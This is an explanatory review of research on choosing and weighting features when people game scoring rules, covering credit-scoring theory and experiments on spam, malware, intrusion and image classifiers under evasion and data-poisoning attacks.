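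The manipulability gain from dropping a feature can never exceed the predictive loss. A designer who could choose every weight freely could set that feature's weight to zero, so having the feature available can't hurt. When costs are known, dropping the feature therefore helps only if it narrows the heterogeneity gap.

In a small example, two uncorrelated features, A and B, each have a variance of 1 and a true weight of 1. The table gives the error beyond $\sigma^2$ when the best amount of shrinkage is used in each case. A feature's ease of faking is its entry in $H^{-1}$. A rule that ignored both features would have an error of 2 beyond $\sigma^2$.

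| Ease of faking | Keep both, same shrinkage | Keep both, separate shrinkage | Drop A, shrink B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 4, B 0.25 | 1.11 | 0.77 | 1.05 |
| A 4, B 4 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.62 |

When A is much easier to fake than B, dropping A gains 0.72 from lower manipulability but loses 1 in prediction. A designer who can shrink the two separately should therefore keep both, with weights of 0.24 on A and 0.83 on B. Ridge has to shrink both to 0.33, which leaves most of B unused, so a designer limited to ridge does better by dropping A. When both are equally easy to fake, shrinking them equally is no disadvantage, and the designer should keep both at weights of 0.23.

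The theorem includes the right factors, but its bound is very loose. In the top row of the table, the actual loss from sharing one penalty is 0.34, while the theorem's heterogeneity term is about 347,000. If A and B had values of 4 and 3.9, the term would still be about 247, and a designer who relied on it would wrongly drop one of them. Calculating the error of each candidate set directly is better, and the search procedure in the same paper does this.

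### Why a ranking by ease of faking fails

A designer can't decide which features to drop just by ranking them by how easy they are to fake. In the table, A is equally easy to fake in both rows, but the designer should drop it in only one.

Correlation between features causes another problem. Kaur and colleagues give an example with four features whose ease of faking is 8, 1.5, 0.8 and 0.5. Their true weights are 1.6, 1.2, 1 and 0.7, so the first feature is both the easiest to fake and the most predictive. It also has a correlation of 0.9 with the second. Dropping the first feature produces a predictive loss of only 0.49, because the second contains most of the same information. If the designer then drops the second feature too, the loss rises to 7.14, compared with 11.2 for using no features. The best set contains every feature except the first.

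The neighbour is worth keeping because it can stand in for the original feature and is harder to fake. In another example, the stand-in has a true weight of zero, so it adds nothing to the prediction when nobody is faking and the rule already includes the original. Ordinary feature selection would discard it as redundant. But if the original is easy enough to fake and the two features are correlated strongly enough, the best design keeps the stand-in and discards the original.

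A third example has two predictive features that are easy to fake and two that are hard to fake. If the two easy features are about equally easy to fake, the best design often keeps both and increases the penalty. As the gap between them grows, it drops the easier one. When both become very easy to fake, it drops both. Kaur and colleagues suggest that if the law requires a formula to include certain features, audits and stricter reporting rules could make those features harder to fake, or closer to equally hard, so that a single penalty works better.

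Shrinking the weights at least a little almost always helps. Accuracy peaks at the best honest fit, so a tiny reduction in the weights from there barely affects accuracy but immediately reduces inflation. Kaur and colleagues prove this under a mild condition and show that the best penalty rises as faking gets easier.

### When the designer does not know the costs

Finding out how easily people can fake a feature may take an experiment, such as the one Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight ran in Kenya. Kaur and colleagues therefore compare some simple rules for cases where the ease of faking is uncertain. In their example, the original feature has a true weight of 1, a stand-in has a true weight of 0, and the correlation between them is 0.98. The original's ease of faking could be anything from 0.5 to 2.5, while the stand-in's is 0.5.

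The designer could keep the honest weights and correct the constant by subtracting 1.5, the midpoint of the possible inflation. Scores would rise by between 0.5 and 2.5, so the remaining inflation could be as much as 1 in either direction, which adds up to 1 to the error when squared. Alternatively, the designer could drop the original and give the stand-in its best honest weight, 0.98. This loses only 0.04 in accuracy, but scores rise by 0.48, which adds 0.23 to the error when squared. A ridge penalty lowers the stand-in's weight to 0.784. The accuracy loss grows to 0.08, but the squared inflation falls to 0.09, so the total falls from 0.27 to 0.17.

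| Rule | Worst-case excess error |
|---|---|
| Honest weights, constant corrected for the midpoint | 1 |
| Drop the original, no shrinkage | 0.270 |
| Ridge on both features | 0.240 |
| Drop the original and shrink the stand-in | 0.172 |
| Drop the original, constant corrected for the stand-in | 0.040 |
| Weights of 0.25 and 0.74, constant corrected | 0.026 |

Kaur and colleagues report the first four rows. Dropping a feature without shrinkage does worse than ridge on both features, and dropping one with shrinkage does best. But the comparison is uneven, because only the rule with honest weights corrects its constant, and that rule puts all its weight on the feature with the uncertain cost.

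The last two rows follow from the same error formula. A designer who drops the original knows exactly how much the stand-in will inflate scores and can subtract it, which leaves an error of only 0.040. Keeping a quarter of the original's weight is even better. A small weight improves accuracy roughly in proportion to its size, while the squared error from the uncertain cost grows with the weight's fourth power, so that error is negligible when the weight is small. In this example, not knowing the cost is a reason to shrink the original's weight heavily, but dropping the original entirely makes sense only if the designer also faces some restriction on the constant or the weights.

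Designers can also be wrong about how people behave. In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) study rules that assume perfectly rational applicants. A lender that sets its cut-off at 8 to accept everyone with an honest score above 6 relies on those below 8 to raise their scores. If people with an honest score of 7 don't, because they dislike the expense or think they have no chance, the lender turns away good borrowers. The researchers call this *over-defence*. The opposite failure, *under-defence*, happens when people change their features more than a rational applicant would. The error formula leaves out one advantage of dropping a feature, which is that the lender doesn't need to predict how people would have changed it.

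Keeping the rule secret is an alternative to removing features, but it can backfire. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) study a designer who updates a rule as applicants arrive one at a time. The applicants can't see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of past ones. In the worst case, hiding the rule multiplies the designer's mistakes by up to about $k/(1-\gamma)$, compared with a public rule. Here $k$ is the largest number of different profiles that applicants can disguise as the same one, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is higher when applicants give more weight to old rules. Part of the reason is that applicants who can't see the rule may change their features even when they have no chance, which makes the data harder to interpret. Under a public rule, they would leave their features alone. This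 worst-case result doesn't show that secrecy usually hurts.

Applicants may also be able to raise their scores without seeing the rule. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings, including loans and hiring, who asked a language model where to direct their effort. The models had no access to the rule, but in most settings their advice raised scores about as much as the standard theory predicts for people who respond to a published rule.

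### Using every signal, but using it less

Correcting the constant stops working when some people are better at gaming than others. For example, some websites are better optimised for search engines, and the designer can't tell a good website from a well-optimised one.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, model this with two traits. A person's natural level $\eta$ is what the designer wants to know, and gaming ability $\gamma$ is how strongly the person responds to incentives. If the score puts weight $\beta$ on the data, the designer sees

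$$x = \eta + m\beta\gamma,$$

where $m$ measures how easy the data are to manipulate in general. A larger weight makes people with high gaming ability move further, so the data reveal less about $\eta$.

In the main numerical example, the two traits are uncorrelated, both have a variance of 1, and $m$ is 1. With the best constant, a weight of $\beta$ gives an error of $(1-\beta)^2 + \beta^4$. A naive designer who chooses the weight from honest data, where $x$ equals $\eta$, sets it to 1. The error is then 1, the same as if the designer had ignored the data.

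A more careful designer would refit the rule after people respond. The best fit to the new data is a weight of 0.5. People game less at that weight, so the next fit is 0.8, then 0.61, and the weight eventually settles at 0.68, where the error is 0.318. But the error is lowest, at 0.289, when the weight is 0.59. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 adds almost no error directly, because 0.68 already fits the data it produces, and it makes the data more informative by reducing gaming. Shrinking the weights in a ridge regression helps for much the same reason.

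The designer has to keep the weight at 0.59 even though 0.74 would fit the resulting data better. Raising the weight would improve predictions until people noticed and responded. A dominant search engine can perhaps keep the weight low, but a bank with many competitors would lose business if it used credit data less than they do. Frankel and Kartik suggest that regulation or collusion could keep the weight low in such a market.

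The recommended reduction is modest. When the two traits are uncorrelated, the best weight is at least about 79 per cent of the weight that repeated refitting would reach. Both weights approach but never reach zero as manipulation gets easier. Frankel and Kartik add that, with several features, the designer should reduce the weight most on those easiest to manipulate. For a credit score, that might mean relying more on the length of someone's credit history and less on how much of their credit limit they are using.

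If low-quality sellers buy the most fake reviews, the faking narrows the gap between good and bad sellers. A little faking can then justify a weight above 1 to widen the gap again, although the best weight is still below the one that refitting would reach. The best weight can exceed the refitted one if the designer also values gaming ability, as a college may value a student's ability to prepare for a test. In the numerical example, this happens once gaming ability makes up more than about 38 per cent of what the designer wants to measure. It can also happen if the designer wants people to put in the effort.

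A famous result in economics seems to recommend the opposite of underweighting. In *Moral Hazard and Observability*, Holmstrom (1979) asked when an employer who can't observe effort should base pay on something besides the final result. The answer became known as the *informativeness principle*. As *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) puts it, a contract should include all signals that are informative about the agent's effort. Suppose an ice cream seller's sales depend on effort and the weather. The seller can't affect the weather, but the employer should still take it into account, because low sales are stronger evidence of low effort on a hot day than on a cold one. A risk-averse seller also dislikes having pay depend on luck, so a better measure of effort makes the job cheaper to fill. *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (2025) states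 that adding signals with new information about the agent's action always reduces the cost of the arrangement.

Frankel and Kartik's result conflicts with Holmstrom's informativeness principle less than it seems to. The employer in Holmstrom's model wants to induce effort, while the designer in Frankel and Kartik's model wants to discover a trait the person already has. The informativeness principle requires a useful signal to affect pay but doesn't specify by how much, and Frankel and Kartik's best weight is always above zero, so neither result supports discarding an informative feature.

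The principle has exceptions. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2017) show that an informative signal may be worthless when the contract faces constraints. For example, if pay is already at its legal minimum, further bad news about effort can't lower it. The case for dropping features is similar, because ridge regression may be unable to make good use of an informative feature if it can't shrink that feature's coefficient without shrinking the others.

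### When changing a feature is an improvement

Frankel and Kartik treat every response as pure gaming, and so do Kaur and colleagues, since their formula holds the true outcome fixed. But changing a causal feature, such as a borrower's payment record, also improves the real outcome. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan are among the researchers who model this possibility, and they ask how classifiers lead people to invest effort. John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt go further, calling strategic classification "causal modeling in disguise" in their paper's title.

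In the causal view, only changes to non-causal features count as gaming. Xie and colleagues measure gaming and improvement separately, using one function for the score and another for a person's true qualification. In their loan data, they treat income and debt ratio as causal and the number of open credit lines as non-causal. They also assume that a unit of effort changes the number of credit lines four times as much as it changes income, so a rule that uses both gives borrowers a strong reason to work on their credit lines rather than their income.

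Whether a feature is causal depends on what the score is meant to predict. Xie and colleagues treat weekly working hours as causal for earning more than $50,000 a year, but as non-causal for qualifying for public assistance.

The linear model needs only a small change to include this. Suppose that raising each feature by one unit raises the true outcome by the corresponding entry of $c$. When people respond, their outcomes improve by $c^\top H^{-1}\theta$, so the inflation term in the error becomes

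$$\big(b + (\theta - c)^\top H^{-1}\theta\big)^2.$$

If each weight equals the feature's causal effect, the bracket is zero without any correction to the constant, and people's scores rise by exactly as much as their outcomes. A causal feature that is easy to change is then useful, and a designer who drops it because it is "manipulable" loses the improvement in outcomes as well as the information.

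Most real features are probably somewhere in between. Suppose borrowers who took a budgeting course average 0.5 higher on repayment, partly, perhaps, because careful people sign up for such courses. If the lender gives the course a weight of 0.5 but the course itself adds only 0.2 to repayment, each new person who takes it to please the lender ends up with a score inflated by 0.3. Cutting the weight to 0.2 would remove that inflation while still rewarding people for taking the course, though the lender would lose some information about who was careful to begin with. The lender may not be able to work out the right weight from old records alone, but could estimate it by offering the course to some borrowers at random and measuring how much better they repay.

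## Experiments on spam and malware filters

The designer of a spam filter never wants spammers to succeed, whereas a lender may want borrowers to respond to its score by paying on time. Researchers can therefore test a cut in features fairly directly by training a filter on fewer features, attacking it and measuring how much the attacker has to change. Two groups that did this reached opposite conclusions. Zhang and colleagues (first published 2015) warn that ordinary feature selection can make evasion easier. Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, report that it makes evasion harder.

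### Choosing features with the attacker in mind

Zhang and colleagues take their warning, that a smaller dictionary leaves a spammer with fewer words to disguise, mostly from earlier studies. Their own contribution is a selection method that allows for this. It uses the hardness of evasion for a set of features $F$:

$$S(F) = \mathbb{E}_{x \text{ malicious}}\big[c(x^*, x)\big], \qquad x^* = \arg\min_{x'} c(x', x) \ \text{ subject to } g(x') < 0$$

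Here $g$ is the filter's score, and a message passes if its score is below zero. The method looks for the set of $m$ features that maximises $G(F) + \lambda S(F)$, where $G$ is accuracy without an attack and $\lambda$ sets how much security counts. Trying every possible set would take too long, so the method builds one up gradually:

1. Start with no features.
2. Add each unused feature in turn to the current set, and train a classifier on each of the resulting sets.
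3. For each classifier, estimate $G$ on held-out data and estimate $S$ by simulating attacks.
4. Divide $\lambda$ by the largest $S$ found in this round, because $S$ tends to grow with the number of features.
5. Keep the feature that gives the highest total, and return to step 2 until the set has $m$ features.

A backward version starts with all the features and removes one at a time.

Zhang and colleagues ran their spam experiment on the TREC 2007 collection of 25,220 legitimate emails and 50,199 spam emails. Each feature recorded whether an email contained a particular word. From the more than 20,000 words in the first 5,000 emails, the researchers kept the 500 most informative about whether an email was spam, with little loss of accuracy. They then chose smaller sets from these 500 words, using either ordinary feature selection or their own method, and trained a linear classifier on each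 set. The simulated spammer could change up to 20 words by disguising suspicious ones or adding innocent ones. It either knew the classifier exactly or planned its attack using a substitute classifier that it had trained on 500 emails.

The researchers set each filter to block 1 per cent of legitimate mail and compared how much spam it caught. On unaltered mail, the two selection methods did about equally well. Under attack, the new method caught significantly more spam from both spammers, whether the filter used 100, 200, 300 or 400 words. But it only slowed the spammers down. With 20 changes, even the spammer with the substitute could get through almost every time if it knew which words the filter used.

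The second experiment used 5,993 malicious and 5,591 legitimate PDF files. The features were counts of 114 keywords, which label embedded objects such as scripts. Removing an object can corrupt a PDF, but adding one is easy, so the simulated attacker could only add keywords, up to 50 per file. The experiment used a non-linear classifier and the backward version of the method. The method again did better on average under attack, but the results varied much more between runs. Few of the differences were statistically significant when the attacker knew the classifier exactly, but most were when the attacker used a substitute classifier.

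The add-only rule helps explain the improvement. The method mostly chose keywords that are more common in malicious files, and an attacker who can only add keywords can't lower those counts. The attacker can still raise other counts to match those of a harmless file.

The method's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. To choose 100 words out of 500, it must evaluate 45,050 candidate sets, training a classifier and simulating attacks for each one. *Adversarial mRMR against Evasion Attacks* (Wu and Li, 2018) presents a faster version that ranks features without training a classifier for every set. In tests on spam and PDF malware, this version also resisted evasion better, with comparable accuracy.

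### The case for smaller models

Bao and colleagues note that a classifier trained on limited data picks up noise. In their illustration, two classes differ on one feature and have the same distribution on a second. With only ten examples of each class, a classifier that uses both features gives some weight to the second by accident. An attacker can then change the classifier's prediction by altering the second feature, which is no longer possible if that feature is dropped.

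They tested the idea with logistic regression, using the lasso to choose features. One dataset contained images of handwritten 7s and 9s, each with 784 pixels. Another recorded how often 1,770 programs, 828 of them ransomware, used each of 232 system functions. The third contained PDF files described by the same kind of keyword counts that Zhang and colleagues used. For each model, they searched for the smallest change to an input that would alter its classification, and measured that change in three ways: the total change across all features, the Euclidean distance, and the largest change to any single feature.

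They then divided each distance by the largest possible distance. If every feature lies between 0 and 1 and the model has $f$ features, the divisor is $f$ for the total change, $\sqrt{f}$ for the Euclidean distance and 1 for the largest single change. A model's security score is the average of the three results.

| Data | Features kept | Security score, relative to all features | Loss of accuracy |
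|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100 of 784 | about 2 times | about 1.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 10 of 784 | 5 times | about 4.5% |
| Ransomware | 50 of 232 | 2 times | very small |
| Ransomware | 10 of 232 | about 3.5 times | about 6% |
| PDF malware | 10 of 114 | 1.7 times | 0.3% |

Part of this improvement comes from dividing the total change by the number of features. Before that division, fooling the full digit model took three times as much total change as fooling the 10-pixel model, so the small model was weaker by that measure. Bao and colleagues report that the small model was four times as strong after the division. These figures are hard to reconcile, because a 78-fold drop in features should have given the small model a 26-fold advantage. The result for the largest change to any single pixel is more convincing because its divisor is 1. By that measure, the 10-pixel model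 was about ten times as hard to fool.

### Count or share

Suppose an attacker has to change 10 features to get past a filter with 100 features, and 4 to get past a filter with 20. The smaller filter is weaker if measured by the number of features changed, but stronger if measured by the share, which is 20 per cent instead of 10. Zhang and colleagues count changes, while Bao and colleagues measure shares, so they can rank the same two filters differently and both be right.

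For a spammer, the number of words to disguise is a better measure than the share. Disguising four words takes less work than disguising ten, and the other 90 words the larger filter checks make no difference because they can stay as they are. The share matters more when a second system checks whether the input looks normal. If that system rejects any input with more than 15 per cent of its features altered, the attacker can get past the 100-feature filter, which requires altering 10 per cent, but not the 20-feature one, which requires altering 20 per cent.

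Bao and colleagues argue that attacks are easier to detect on models with fewer features. They found that the statistical distance between altered and genuine examples grew as they removed features. But the distance between two sets of genuine examples grew at about the same rate, so a detector that has to tolerate ordinary variation may gain little from removing features.

The dispute doesn't affect Zhang and colleagues' main result. They compared two ways of choosing the same number of features, and dividing both results by the same number doesn't change which method did better.

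The attacker's freedom to make large changes also matters. Suppose a linear filter scores a malicious case $g$ above the cut-off. Ignoring limits on the features' values, an attacker who spreads the change across all the features must change each by at least

$$\frac{g}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

where the $w_i$ are the weights. An attacker who wants the smallest total change should work on the feature with the largest weight, and needs a change of $g / \max_i |w_i|$. The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights, so it tends to help against many small changes. Keeping the largest weight low helps against a few big ones.

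For example, suppose one filter gives a single feature a weight of 2, and another gives each of eight features a weight of 0.5. Both score a malicious case, with every feature at its maximum of 1, at 2 above the cut-off. An attacker who can lower every feature by 0.5 reaches the cut-off on the eight-feature filter but gets only halfway there on the single-feature filter. An attacker who can set features to zero needs four changes to reach the cut-off on the eight-feature filter and one on the single-feature filter.

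This is the reasoning behind weight evenness, which researchers define as

$$E = \frac{2}{d-1}\Big(d - \sum_{k=1}^{d} s_k\Big)$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $s_k$ is the share of the total absolute weight held by the $k$ largest weights. It is much cheaper to calculate than hardness of evasion because it requires no simulated attacks. But when Zhang and colleagues trained 200 linear classifiers on different samples of 200 emails, the correlation between the two measures was almost zero. They suggest that evenness fails because it ignores the data. A filter that gives ten words equal weight and blocks any email with six or more has an evenness of 1 whatever the spam looks like. If a typical spam email contains all ten words, the spammer must remove five, but if it contains six, removing one is enough.

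Deliberately evening out the weights can still make a classifier more secure. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) describes Drebin, a linear detector of malicious Android apps that attackers could fool by adding very few features. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) reports that training the same kind of classifier with an upper and lower limit on every weight made the detector more secure. This is compatible with the near-zero correlation, because the 200 spam classifiers probably differed in evenness mostly by chance, while the weight limits changed it on purpose.

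A filter can't both spread its weight evenly across many features and keep the model small by setting most weights to zero. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) proposes a penalty that lets a designer choose a balance between the two.

### Attacking the choice of features

An attacker who can tamper with the training data can interfere with feature selection. This is a realistic risk when users help label the data, for example by marking emails as spam. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues tested such attacks on PDF malware detection in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (2015), using the lasso, ridge regression and the elastic net, which combines the penalties of the other two.

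The experiment started with 300 training files for each model and added up to 75 poisoned ones. To design each poisoned file, the attack repeatedly retrained the model and adjusted the file's keyword counts in whichever direction increased the model's error most. With 75 poisoned files, the lasso's error rate rose from 2 per cent to 20 per cent, and the other two methods did slightly better. Copying random training files and giving them the wrong label did much less damage. Poisoned files designed on a similar dataset worked about as well as those designed on the real training data.

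The features changed before the error rate got that high. Xiao and colleagues compared the $k$ most heavily weighted features before and after the attack, using the index

$$I = \frac{rd - k^2}{k(d-k)}$$

where $d$ is the number of features available and $r$ is the number that appear in both sets. The index is 1 if the sets are identical and about 0 if they overlap only by chance. For example, two random sets of 30 keywords out of 114 would share about eight. With less than 5 per cent of the training data poisoned, or about 15 files, the lasso's index fell close to zero.

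Ridge regression held up better, perhaps because it spreads weight over more features and so depends less on any one training file. A model with few features can therefore be vulnerable to poisoned training data even before anyone tries to evade it. Xiao and colleagues also describe, but didn't test, a subtler attack in which the poisoned files lead the designer to select features that are easy to fake later.

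### Features that the attacker has to keep

Malware needs some features to work. For example, a PDF that infects a computer by running a script has to contain the script. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) calls a feature *conserved* if changing it alone would stop the malware from working.

To find conserved features, which a malicious PDF needs to stay malicious, the researchers deleted each object from a malicious PDF and opened the result in a sandbox, an isolated system that records what a file does. If the file was still malicious, the object wasn't essential. They then replaced each remaining object with one from a harmless file and tested again. For SL2013, a detector that uses 6,087 features of a PDF's internal structure, they found only eight conserved features.

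EvadeML attacks a detector by inserting, deleting and swapping objects in a malicious PDF at random. It keeps the versions the detector rates most harmless and checks in a sandbox that they still work. The table shows how many of 100 malicious PDFs EvadeML failed to disguise from each detector. The last two columns are for detectors repeatedly retrained on simulated attacks, which altered the features directly without producing a working PDF.

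| Detector | Features | Original | Retrained | Retrained, with conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 6,087 | 16 | 62 | 87 |
| Hidost | 961 | 2 | 70 | 100 |
| PDFRate, numerical values | 135 | 2 | 100 | not tested |
| PDFRate, zero or non-zero | 135 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Hidost is a revision of SL2013 that merges features with similar meanings, partly to make evasion harder. It has less than a sixth as many features, yet EvadeML evaded it more often than SL2013. PDFRate uses 135 features, including file size and keyword counts. Recording only whether each value was zero, without dropping any features, stopped EvadeML completely but was less effective against some other attacks.

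A version of SL2013 that used only the eight conserved features also stopped EvadeML completely, but it was a poor detector. At a setting that wrongly flagged 4 per cent of harmless files, it missed 11 per cent of malicious ones. Other attacks got past detectors of this kind. One hid malicious scripts in parts of the file that SL2013 and Hidost don't examine. Another encoded object names in a form that PDF readers can decode but PDFRate's software couldn't, and it defeated the conserved-feature version of PDFRate every time.

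Ordinary feature selection doesn't reliably find the conserved features. When Tong and colleagues used the lasso to cut SL2013 to eight features, only three were conserved, and the resulting detector was easy to evade. The lasso had to keep 510 features before it included all eight conserved ones. It selects features that separate malicious from harmless files in existing data, and some of those reflect attackers' habits. Malware authors often leave a PDF's author field blank, for instance, but they could easily fill it in.

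The conserved features helped most in training. The researchers kept all the features but held the conserved ones fixed in their simulated attacks. The resulting detectors also resisted attacks that they hadn't seen in training. The retrained PDFRate stopped 98 per cent of the files with rewritten object names, even though that attack disguises the conserved features. By contrast, most detectors that the researchers had retrained on EvadeML's own output failed completely against an attack called MalGAN, which adds features typical of harmless files.

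### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments support both sides of the dispute, depending on the attacker. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) trained neural networks to recognise intrusions in network traffic, using between 12 and 123 features. The attacker knew the network exactly and could change every feature by up to a fixed amount. Attacks were generally more successful when the network used more features, which is consistent with the formula for many small changes. If each feature can move by 0.1, the attacker can make changes totalling 12.3 across 123 features but only 3 across 30.

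At two of the attack strengths, however, networks with the smallest set, 12 features, were easier to fool than networks with 30, probably because every change then affected an important feature. The 12-feature networks were also less accurate on ordinary traffic. elShehaby and Matrawy recommend about 30 features for this dataset, but they acknowledge that real intruders rarely know this much about a detector, and that traffic features constrain one another in ways their attack ignored.

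*On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2026) compared four ways of reducing a set of more than 260 malware features, using five types of classifier. Two of the methods rank features, one by the information they carry and the other by how much accuracy falls when their values are shuffled. Both usually reduced the damage from attacks, though none of the four methods did so in every case. The other two, recursive feature elimination and principal component analysis (which replaces the features with a smaller number of combinations), often increased the damage when the attacker added the same amount to every feature.

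They score a reduction by taking the drop in performance that an attack causes before it and subtracting the drop afterwards. This score can favour a bad classifier. If an attack lowers accuracy from 90 to 60 per cent with all the features, and from 70 to 55 per cent with fewer, the reduction scores +15 points, although the smaller model is less accurate both with and without an attack. Some of their attacks also corrupted training labels, but none targeted the selection step, so they don't test the weakness that Xiao and colleagues found.

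The clearest recent support for cutting features comes from Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*. They point out that the size of a change hardly matters for malware, because the victim never looks at the code. An attacker can add as much useless material as needed, provided the program still runs. So they chose 40 features of Windows programs that are hard to change, or at least to reduce, without the source code. They compared these with EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features, by running eight attacks on each of 200 malicious programs. In the table, detection is the chance that a model scores a random malicious program above a random harmless one, and robustness is the share of programs that no attack could disguise.

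| Model | Detection, 40 features | Robustness, 40 features | Detection, EMBER | Robustness, EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.7% | 93.5% | 88.6% | 0% |

The researchers also automated the choice of features to remove. They used 1,033 examples of disguised malware to find which EMBER features the attacks had ever lowered, and dropped those. No attack succeeded against a random forest trained on the remaining features, and its detection rate was 95.2 per cent. Keeping all the features and training on the disguised examples raised detection to 97.6 per cent, but about 5 per cent of the attacks succeeded. The automated method can protect only against the kinds of change in its examples, so a new attack could lower a feature that it kept.

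Gimenez and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for a *monotonic* detector, whose score never falls when a feature rises. If attackers can only raise the features, they cannot lower the score. The guarantee does not hold for features that measure proportions, because adding text lowers the share of everything else in the file. Requiring monotonicity also reduces detection. With the 40 features, the best monotonic model had a detection figure of only 76.2 per cent.

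Leaving in one easily changed feature can undo the benefit of selecting the others carefully. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) tested a reduced feature set focused on website infrastructure, which is relatively hard to fake. The set still included the state of the site's security certificate, which is easy to improve. Almost all of the lowest-cost successful attacks started by improving the certificate. Where that was possible, the median cost of evasion was between one and two units, where one unit is the cost of the easiest change. Raising the cost of changing other features made little difference unless it also removed the low-cost attacks.

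Removing every feature an attacker can change may leave a classifier too little information to be accurate. In *NetGuise* (2026), a study of network traffic classifiers, restricting a classifier to features the attacker couldn't shape reduced evasion but substantially lowered accuracy on ordinary traffic. Letting the classifier observe each connection for longer kept accuracy high and also reduced evasion substantially, because the attacker had disguised only the start of each connection.

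There is less direct evidence on feature selection in fraud detection, but researchers have begun to make the simulated attacks more realistic. *FraudBench* (2026), a set of robustness tests for fraud and credit-risk models, argues that such tests need to specify which features can change, within what ranges, and how the features depend on one another. According to *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025), a fraudster can often alter self-reported income, transaction frequency or device details, but not a date of birth or the age of an account. A test that lets every feature change by the same amount would treat account age as being as easy to alter as self-reported income, and could lead a bank to drop account age instead.

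## Experiments on neural networks with compressed or masked inputs

The designer of a spam filter can delete a word from its list, but an image classifier learns its features, such as a pattern that responds to fur, from thousands of pixel values during training. Language models learn features from sequences of words in a similar way. Removing a single pixel from an image hardly affects any learned feature, so designers who want to reduce the input usually apply compression or masking to all of it.

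Attackers can also alter images more freely than text, because they can change every pixel by an amount too small to notice, whereas disguising a word leaves a visible trace. Researchers call an input altered to fool a model an *adversarial example*. The best-known defence is *adversarial training*, or training the network on simulated attacks, as Tong and colleagues did with PDF detectors. It takes a lot of computation, which is one reason to try reducing the input instead.

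### Larger inputs

Many tiny changes can add up to a large one. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, start from a single unit that computes a weighted sum of $d$ inputs. Designers normally begin training with weights of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so that the sum stays about the same size however many inputs there are. An attacker who moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the most harmful direction changes the sum by about

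$$d \times \epsilon \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \epsilon\sqrt{d}.$$

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and move the sum by only about $\epsilon$. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image contains 3,072 numbers, and a 256-by-256 one contains 64 times as many, so the same invisible change has about eight times the effect on the larger image.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that vulnerability grows in this way for many common types of network before training. To test whether it still does after training, they enlarged the images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, to as much as 256 pixels a side by copying pixels. This added no information, and networks trained on the larger images were no more accurate, but they were more vulnerable. Their sensitivity to small changes grew with the square root of the input size.

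Adversarial training weakened the effect of image size and eventually removed it, though it also reduced accuracy somewhat. The researchers then tested photographs with real detail, and adversarially trained networks balanced accuracy and robustness better on the full images than on shrunken ones. The extra pixels were a liability under ordinary training, but adversarial training could use the information in them.

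### Useful features that are easy to change

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) show in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that, besides fitting noise, networks rely on patterns that people can't see but that predict the right answer. Removing these patterns can therefore make a network less accurate, while removing noise would not. Bao and colleagues' argument that small models are safer because they have less noise to fit by accident does not cover these patterns.

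They define a feature as a function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

and robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. Suppose a faint texture has the value 1 in 90 per cent of cat photos and −1 in 90 per cent of dog photos. The average is then 0.8. If an invisible change can always reverse the texture, the average under attack is −1. The texture is useful but fragile, and ordinary training has no reason to avoid it.

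To test whether such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image very slightly so that an ordinary network misclassified it, then replaced the correct label with the network's wrong answer. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on normal ones. When they had picked the wrong labels at random, it got 63.3 per cent right on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent for guessing. In a harder version, they gave every image of a class the same wrong label, so the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The network still got 43.7 per cent right, which it could only have learned to do from the invisible changes.

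This also helps explain why an attack designed for one network often fools another, since both have probably learned the same fragile features.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile features from the data. For each original image, they built a new image that produced nearly the same values in the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network. They started each new image from an unrelated photograph so that features the adversarially trained network ignored would no longer predict the label. A network trained normally on the new images had some resistance to attack.

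The resistance is limited. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and tested the networks against attacks of different strengths. The table shows the networks' accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel value (on a scale of 0 to 255) by up to 3 or up to 8.

| Training | No attack | Changes up to 3 | Changes up to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
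| Ordinary, original images | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary, "robust" images | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |

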